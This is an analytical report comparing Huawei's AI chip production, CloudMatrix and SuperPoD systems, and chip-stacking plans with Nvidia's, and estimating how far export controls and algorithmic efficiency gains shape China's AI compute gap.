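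If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis was wrong about the total but largely right about HBM. Epoch AI estimates 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 it counts for 2025. All the growth in the total comes from a chip without HBM, which accounts for half the units and 43% of the peak compute but less than a third of the memory bandwidth.

Foreign HBM supports another 43% of the compute. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the stockpile in 2026, so in 2027 it would have to replace about 340,000 H100-equivalents before its output could grow. CXMT's expansion might supply enough memory to do that, but the yields Reuters reported make the estimate for the 950DT look optimistic. Limited production of HBM3E in November or December is too late to supply many chips in 2026, so most of the 240,000 would need memory that CXMT or XMC had made earlier.

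SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would rise from about 300,000 910Cs to more than 5 million if it had enough HBM to match all of China's leading-edge logic. By the definition used here, that makes the HBM control strongly binding. SemiAnalysis argues for tighter controls and has an interest in a high estimate, but Beijing's behaviour also suggests that the control is binding. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its HBM restrictions but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

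Rising prices are another sign that chips are in short supply. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs held back production, according to Reuters. Huawei admitted at its September event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### The gap with Nvidia

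Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average, so it produces about 25 times as much compute.

For the years to 2028, Epoch AI leaves out stockpiles, smuggling and cheaper memory, and asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. On that basis the gap is much wider, at nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. It is the product of how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

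| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total gap in compute | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total gap in memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory that ends up in working chips, so it depends on yields as well as the number of wafers. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT's yields improve and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba compete for it. Even with better yields, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

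If this forecast holds, the controls on chipmaking tools will matter more as the HBM controls matter less. Once Huawei has enough memory, it will be limited by how much computing power it can put next to each gigabyte. That depends on SMIC's transistor density and on how many working dies SMIC can make. Huawei could pair more logic with each HBM stack, but SMIC's capacity might then limit its output.

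The ninefold advantage is less certain than the others because it depends on an Nvidia chip that doesn't exist yet. In early reports, the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main product for 2028, had about 1 TB of memory. Nvidia has since considered as little as 192 GB because it is also short of HBM, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, the same supply of memory would make about a quarter as many Rubin Ultras, and the gap in compute would shrink accordingly. Part of Nvidia's projected lead therefore comes from putting less memory in each chip, which would also limit what each chip could do.

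Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth because its chips' memory is fast relative to their computing power. In 2026, its HBM-equipped chips provide slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. By this measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM equals 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth may be the fairer comparison for serving models, where memory speed is often the limit, but the gap is still very large.

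### Smuggling and the 2030 scenario

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and several times as much at the prices sources described to Reuters. Smuggling only as much HBM as it bought at home would still double Huawei's output of HBM-equipped chips, but would barely change its position against Nvidia.

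Epoch AI assumes that China's DRAM capacity will reach 2 million wafer starts a month in 2030, well above some analysts' estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30% of it will be used for HBM. That would be 600,000 wafers a month, 18 times the level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow between 2028 and 2030, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

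The calculation depends on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. It also assumes that production of logic dies would keep up with memory, which is far from certain. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies holds about 21 H100-equivalents. If N+4 raised that by 20%, in line with its projected density, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would take 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month before any packaging losses. SMIC's estimated 2027 capacity for all advanced chips is 80,000 wafers a month. Huawei would need most of that capacity, or large fabs of its own, so Epoch AI's range is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

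According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, claims to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Even if they succeed, the remaining 30% could include the parts that limit AI chip production. For example, Huawei can't ship an Ascend chip without memory, even if the logic and packaging are Chinese.

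### How the counts compare

The estimates for 2025 once ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. They have since converged near the top.

| Source | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 from CXMT's HBM |
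| IDC, a market research firm | 812,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's expectation, according to the Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million |

The IDC figure, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), is the most useful check because IDC counted shipments after the year had ended. SemiAnalysis had forecast almost the same number the previous September, which is some evidence for its method. The Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of about four.

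The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. It said SemiAnalysis had forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for that year, but SemiAnalysis' own article gives 805,000. The error only partly affects the council's conclusion, which rests on the high case as well as the median one. In the high case, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027.

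Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 falls between the council's two cases of about 650,000 and 1.3 million. The council assumed Nvidia would ship 6.75 million chips in 2026, while Epoch AI assumed 5.9 million. Both still put Huawei's share in the low single digits, so that finding holds under quite large changes to the inputs.

Huawei's figures are hard to convert into a number of chips. David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. He did not say how many chips the systems contained or when Huawei had shipped them. If each had 384 chips, like Huawei's best-known system, the total would be more than 384,000.

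Huawei accounts for only about half of the Chinese industry. Of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards that IDC counted in China in 2025, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. These counts are not adjusted for performance, and they are broken down by seller, not by foundry. Even if the other Chinese companies matched Huawei's compute in 2026, which is a generous assumption because many of their chips are weaker, China's total would be under 8% of Nvidia's.

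Imports could change China's supply faster than any of these production plans. The council considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have added more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. According to Brookings, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but as of mid-May, Beijing's objections had kept all ten from buying any.

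## Whether larger systems and stacked chips make up for weaker ones

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has less than a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei compensates by connecting 384 of them into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, which has more total computing power, memory and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's 72-chip rack. But it needs more than five times as many chips, and the controls work by keeping chips scarce. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, but its AI chips will not use the technique until 2030.

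### When many chips can replace a fast one

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among several. They can give each chip some of the layers, a slice of every layer, or a different batch of data. In each case the chips have to exchange results, and a chip does no useful work while waiting for data. Engineers track this with utilisation, the share of a system's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. Five chips at 20% utilisation do the same amount of work as two of the same chips at 50%.

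Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek's, use a design called mixture of experts, which creates a lot of this traffic. Each layer holds hundreds of small networks, the experts, and sends each token (a short piece of text) to only a few of them, such as eight of 256 in DeepSeek-R1. The chips must send the token's data to wherever those experts are and bring the results back.

DeepSeek's engineers calculated how fast the links need to be in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), their technical report on that family of models. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the internal width of an expert. Each visit to an expert then takes:

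- 6 × h × d operations, because the expert applies three matrices of h × d numbers and each takes a multiplication and an addition per number
- 3 × h bytes of traffic, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back

Dividing the number of operations by the number of bytes sent between chips gives 2 × d operations per byte. In the largest V4 model d is 3,072, so the ratio is 6,144, and each GB/s of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS). With faster links than that, the chips can do all their communicating while they compute, and more bandwidth adds little.

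By this test, a 910C, at 780 TFLOPS, needs 127 GB/s and has about 400 GB/s. A Blackwell chip, at 2,500 TFLOPS, needs 407 GB/s. It has 900 GB/s to chips in its own rack but only 100 GB/s to chips in other racks. Nvidia's software therefore has to keep expert traffic within 72 chips, while Huawei's can spread it over 384. Huawei's strategy depends on slower chips being able to work with slower links. The calculation leaves out all other traffic and assumes perfect timing, so real systems need bandwidth well above these minimums.

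### Inside the CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four ordinary processors, and the other four hold switches. Each server contains seven switch chips, and each of those connects to 16 more in the switch racks, 112 in all. The links leaving a server can carry as much as the links inside it, so all 384 chips can send at full speed at once, which makes the network "non-blocking". Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server.

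The table compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The figures for chip speed and memory come from TechPowerUp, the link speeds from Epoch AI, and the power ratios from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). A PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, and all computing speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
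| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed per chip | 780 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.31 |
| Peak speed of the system | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory per chip | 128 GB | 192 GB | 0.67 |
| Memory of the system | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Memory bandwidth of the system | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.44 |
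| Power draw | – | – | 4.1 |
| Peak speed per watt | – | – | 0.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | – | – | 0.5 |

Huawei's system does better than Nvidia's on every whole-system measure except power, but worse on every measure per chip and per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that it uses 2.3 times as much power per operation, rather than 2.5.

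The network accounts for part of the extra power. Electrical signals fade over a few metres of copper, so a system spread over 16 racks needs optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electricity and light. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. They say the system has no copper links, while Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses copper within racks. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar design in 2022 but never put it into production because the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

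Linking Huawei's 910C chips into a CloudMatrix makes some models easier to run than on scattered chips, but it doesn't add to China's total compute, which still depends on chip and memory production. A CloudMatrix contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's rack contains 144 and 576. Huawei therefore uses 5.3 times as many of each to get 1.7 times the arithmetic performance. The system counts as about 300 H100-equivalents, the same as its chips would count separately.

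### What cheap electricity can offset

Patel and colleagues argue that power is not a limiting factor in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has in total. They are almost certainly right at Huawei's present output. If an NVL72 draws 130 kW, a round figure for illustration, a CloudMatrix would draw about 530 kW, or 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents. If all those chips were that inefficient, they would need about 1.5 GW, the output of one large power station.

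The cost of the extra electricity is also manageable. To match one Nvidia rack, Huawei's system uses about 1.7 million more kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to roughly $137,000 a year, less than 5% of the price of 72 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each. Huawei's electricity bill would equal Nvidia's only if Chinese power cost 40% as much as American power, but buyers who can't get Blackwell chips have no reason to insist on equal bills. They also have to pay for larger cooling and power equipment.

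Cheap power therefore offsets most of the inefficiency, as long as chips are scarcer than power. The inefficiency would matter more at the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI considers possible in 2030. Those would need 21 to 32 GW at the 910C's efficiency, though later chips should be more efficient.

### Measurements of serving

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 chips for prefill (reading prompts) and 160 for decode (writing answers), with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and the model's numbers rounded to 8 bits. They compared the speeds they measured with figures that other teams had published for Nvidia's H100 and its China version, the H800.

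| Tokens per second, per chip | Ascend 910C | H100, open-source software | H800, DeepSeek's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, as run | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill, ideal balance between experts | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 in service; 2,325 in a test |
| Decode, per TFLOPS of peak speed | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.93 in service; 1.17 in a test |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed with about 76% of its peak arithmetic performance. That is a good result for Huawei, but the comparison isn't controlled. Different teams ran the tests, the 910C used smaller decode batches (96 requests against 128), and the H100 took slightly longer per token. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei scientist said the results were published to build confidence in Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*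 reports that DeepSeek's own earlier testing put the 910C at roughly 60% of an H100 for inference. The two figures may differ because Huawei's engineers had more time to tune the software.

Neither test used Blackwell, the chip in the rack that CloudMatrix is supposed to beat. Epoch AI also cites tests of a newer Blackwell rack in which changing only the serving software raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. A favourable comparison with an H100 in 2025 is weak evidence of how the systems compare now, and Epoch AI considers the evidence from production use too limited to conclude that Huawei's system design makes up for its hardware disadvantage.

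One of Zuo and colleagues' smaller experiments gives more convincing evidence about the network. They split each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other communicated. This raised decode speed by 6% to 9%, whereas developers of the H100 software had reported 35% from the same technique. CloudMatrix gained less because its chips already spent less time waiting for each other.

### Training and software

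Training is harder on a system than inference because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of the CUDA software layer that programmers use on Nvidia chips, is much less mature. In August 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run of its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

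Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation reached 30.0%, compared with 18.9% in a baseline run on 4,000 chips. The team simulated around 10,000 designs to find model dimensions that suited the hardware, but a lab with its own model design may not want to change it to suit the chips.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend processors. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports a narrower claim by Huawei that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips. The narrower account is safer, and it fits the South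 China Morning Post's observation at the time that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

By July 2026 there was better evidence for post-training, the shorter stage in which developers adjust a finished model's behaviour. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes post-training all 1.6 trillion parameters of the larger model, V4-Pro, on CloudMatrix hardware. With the published recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%, and communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Expert traffic made up only 7.6% of the total. Most of the delay came from passing data between groups of layers and from combining the results of slices and batches.

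Some computing time was also wasted. The slowest single operation, the backward pass of DeepSeek's attention method, took up nearly 17% of computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of it. The rest went on moving data around the chip. The team cut attention layers into fewer slices, scheduled useful work during waits, merged small operations and used an AI agent to rewrite the slow ones. Utilisation rose to 34.22%.

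For that job, the software changes were worth nearly as much as tripling the number of chips, and no export control applies to them. Another gain of the same size would be hard to achieve, however, because it would require 100% utilisation. The run also doesn't show that Ascend chips can pre-train a leading model. Pre-training V4-Pro meant processing more than 32 trillion tokens.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) gives the most detailed timings for a full CloudMatrix-sized job. A team from Huawei and Zhejiang University trained a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 910Cs. The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing and 31.4% waiting for communication. Expert traffic alone accounted for 19.5%, although the links are about three times as fast as DeepSeek's formula requires. Utilisation was 19.1%, but this assumes a peak of 353 TFLOPS per die, whereas the usual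 specification implies 390, so it isn't directly comparable with the other utilisation figures. The same software reached 48% utilisation with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on 64 chips.

Huawei is trying to make its chips easier to program. The Ascend 950 can run CUDA-style code, which earlier Ascends could not, and Huawei has published much of CANN's source code. Epoch AI thinks export controls could help Huawei by pushing Chinese labs onto Ascend, where their complaints would show Huawei what to fix. That process is at an early stage.

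### Systems of 8,192 chips

Huawei's next systems are much larger. Epoch AI lists the main ones as follows, counting link speed in one direction:

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Due late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Due late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
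| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | 2028 |

At this size Huawei gives up the non-blocking network. To keep one, every layer of switches would have to carry the full traffic of all the chips, and a larger system needs more layers. At CloudMatrix's 18 transceivers per chip, 8,192 chips would need about 147,000 of them, before allowing for the extra layers and faster links. Assuming for illustration that each transceiver fails once in 10 million hours on average, a CloudMatrix would have a failure every 60 days and the larger system one every three days. Even small systems have reliability problems. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) list downtime in the wiring between chips among the problems with Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

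Huawei instead arranges the network in levels. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links that may be congested.

The 1 TB/s in the table is injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can push data into the network. In Nvidia's rack, data also arrives at that rate wherever it is going, but in a SuperPoD it might not. If the links between pods could carry only a quarter of what the chips inject, a chip sending everything to another pod would get 250 GB/s, though the specification sheet would still list 1 TB/s. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send to the other half, would be a more useful figure, but Huawei has not published it.

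Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network well. By DeepSeek's formula, an Ascend 950 running at 1,000 TFLOPS (8-bit) needs only 163 GB/s, so the network could deliver a sixth of the injection bandwidth and still keep up. Huawei says 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long. If so, the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Spreading the experts across more chips also gives each chip fewer to run. In Zuo and colleagues' test, each of the 320 decode dies held one expert, while each H800 in DeepSeek's own service held three.

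That example also suggests a limit, because DeepSeek-R1 already had only one expert per die on 160 chips, and a system 50 times larger can't spread the model much further. The extra size should help more with training, where Sun and colleagues found that chips spent almost a third of each step waiting. The slower long-distance links will matter in training.

Chip supply also limits how many of these systems Huawei can build. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would be enough for 39. Each system would provide about 4,100 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as 15 racks of Nvidia's average 2026 chip.

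### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

At the ISCAS engineering conference in May 2026, Huawei presented a plan for improving its chips without finer lithography. Under this approach, which it calls tau scaling, Huawei aims to reduce the time (tau) a system spends moving and processing data at every level, from a transistor switching to a message crossing the network. According to Ahmad and Wagner, engineers elsewhere call this system-technology co-optimization.

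The most ambitious part is LogicFolding. Huawei divides a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the chip on a long wire. Shorter wires carry signals faster and need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost signals. Huawei joins the dies with hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads directly together. The solder bumps in HBM are too large and too far apart to connect logic split this way.

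Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. The October teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro described a computing die on top of a die of caches. That is closer to an established technique AMD uses than to splitting the logic itself, so Huawei may be folding only parts of the chip at first.

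As with the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei's density figures count the transistors on both stacked dies but the area of only one, while a foundry's figures describe a single layer of silicon. Two stacked N+3 dies, each with 113 million transistors per square millimetre, would count as 226 million, but SMIC would have printed the transistors no finer and used twice as much wafer. Huawei's roadmap reaches 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, a density Huawei calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert these figures to 215 million and 295 million on the Bohr metric. They think the jump in 2031 implies a third layer, some use of EUV or much denser printing with DUV.

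Huawei's method also raises the figures for its rivals, whose dies are denser to begin with. Ahmad and Wagner apply it to AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, and get 460 million in 2026, well above Huawei's converted target for 2031.

Stacking is also much harder for an AI chip than for a phone chip. Epoch AI starts from a phone die of 137 mm² that yields 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%. If the factory bonded dies without testing them first, about half the phone stacks would work, but only 1% or 2% of the stacks of 800 mm² dies. With 400 mm² dies, like those in the Ascend 950, about 12% of stacks would work. Testing first and bonding only good dies avoids most of that loss, though the bonding itself can still fail. Heat is another problem, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds.

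The export controls have less effect on chip stacking than on lithography. Epoch AI finds that the rules don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, including machines made by Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. Stacks of three or more layers need more through-silicon vias, though, and the rules cover some of the equipment for making them.

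LogicFolding, if it works, would let Huawei pair more arithmetic with each stack of HBM. Epoch AI expects that to be the gap that matters most by 2028. But Huawei's roadmap limits the technique to phone chips until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Until then, Huawei plans to double the Ascend's performance with each of the next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon in every package. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates they would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend.

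## Whether efficient algorithms make up for less compute

Chinese labs can also make up for having fewer chips by using algorithms that need less computation per model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. Export controls don't cover the algorithms behind such a model, but American labs can use most of the same algorithms and have far more compute to run them on. At the rate of efficiency gains most researchers estimate, a lab with a tenth of the compute should be much more than three months behind, so Chinese labs must be getting help from other sources too.

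### Four ways to need less compute

An ordinary model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of the groups, called experts, into which many of its parameters are divided. V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on each token. An ordinary model of that size would need 33 times as much arithmetic. That ratio overstates the saving, because a much smaller ordinary model could match V4-Pro. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use an estimate from earlier research that the mixture-of-experts design halves the compute needed for a given quality. The design saves no memory, because every expert has to be ready for use. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would need 17 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT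 chips with 96 GB of memory each.

Attention is the step in which a model consults the earlier text. In its basic form, the model stores an entry for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. The total work grows with the square of the text's length, and the stored entries, called the KV cache, take up scarce HBM. DeepSeek-V4 reduces both costs as follows:

1. It merges the entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one.
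2. A small scoring network, which uses cheap 4-bit arithmetic, ranks the merged entries by their relevance to the new token.
3. The model runs full attention only on the highest-ranked entries and on the most recent tokens, which it keeps unmerged.

Other layers skip the ranking and merge many more tokens into each entry. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much KV cache. The savings are smaller on short texts because attention is a smaller part of the work.

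*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report on a smaller model, shrinks the cache further by sharing stored entries between layers and keeping them in 4-bit form. The main cache needs 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, so a million-token conversation occupies about 0.9 GB. With the design of DeepSeek's first model, it would have occupied about 390 GB, or the memory of four 950DTs. The new model also uses only half its layers to read most of a prompt, which nearly halves the work of that step. These savings mostly help with serving users and reduce the need for HBM.

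Shorter numbers save memory too. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits, which would cut the 17 chips to nine. Post-training uses the rounded numbers, so the model learns to tolerate the errors. On existing chips, multiplying 4-bit parameters by 8-bit data is no faster than using 8 bits for both, so the gain so far is in memory. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could be a third more efficient at this mixed multiplication. TPP accounts for the length of the numbers, so a chip that runs 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. Shorter numbers therefore let a lab do more with chips that stay under a TPP limit.

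In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trains its own specialist models for tasks such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to imitate them. Labs can also distil a competitor's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. The amounts of data are small. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

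Distillation works best for narrow skills and for copies that aren't much smaller than the original. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

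### What a training bill leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 drew wide attention to the efficiency of Chinese AI. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run had used 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the company's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to about $5.6 million. The company said this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, an illustrative price, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $61 million, or 11 times the reported figure.

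The cost of a final training run leaves out other spending, most of all on experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying ideas from American labs has not freed them from doing their own research. The cost of a final run also leaves out data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

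Counting operations gives a more useful comparison than counting dollars. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. This estimate leaves out attention, experiments and post-training, but it allows a rough comparison between models.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training operations |
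|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, before post-training, matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests the company had held back. By this count, V4.1-Flash took 45% of the compute V4-Pro did and came five months later. If that pace continued, the compute needed for a given quality would fall about sevenfold in a year. Two models from one company are thin evidence for a trend, and DeepSeek chose the tests. DeepSeek also credits part of the gain to better training data, so not all of it comes from better algorithms.

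### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its own best guess, including post-training, is 10, with a plausible range of 2 to 50.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only 1.6 times a year, but it holds data and model size fixed, which excludes two of the main sources of improvement. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, starts from the price of running open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware and gets about 3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks only at the models with the best algorithms at each date and gets about 9 times,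 with a range of 3 to 40.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates put the halving time at 6 to 8 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns running models.

The highest estimate is probably the most relevant to a lab that is catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the smallest training run that reaches a known capability halves in size every two months. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often distil from a model that has achieved it. The estimate may be too high, because the post fits each trend to a few models, and some trends start from inefficient ones such as xAI's Grok. In a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum, the author replies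 that capability levels without those models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

### From efficiency to months of delay

Suppose two labs use the same algorithms and one has ten times as much compute. The smaller lab can train today's leading model once efficiency has improved tenfold. If efficiency doubles every T months, that takes:

delay = T × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × T

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and making up for a tenfold gap in compute takes 25 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, making up the gap takes exactly a year.

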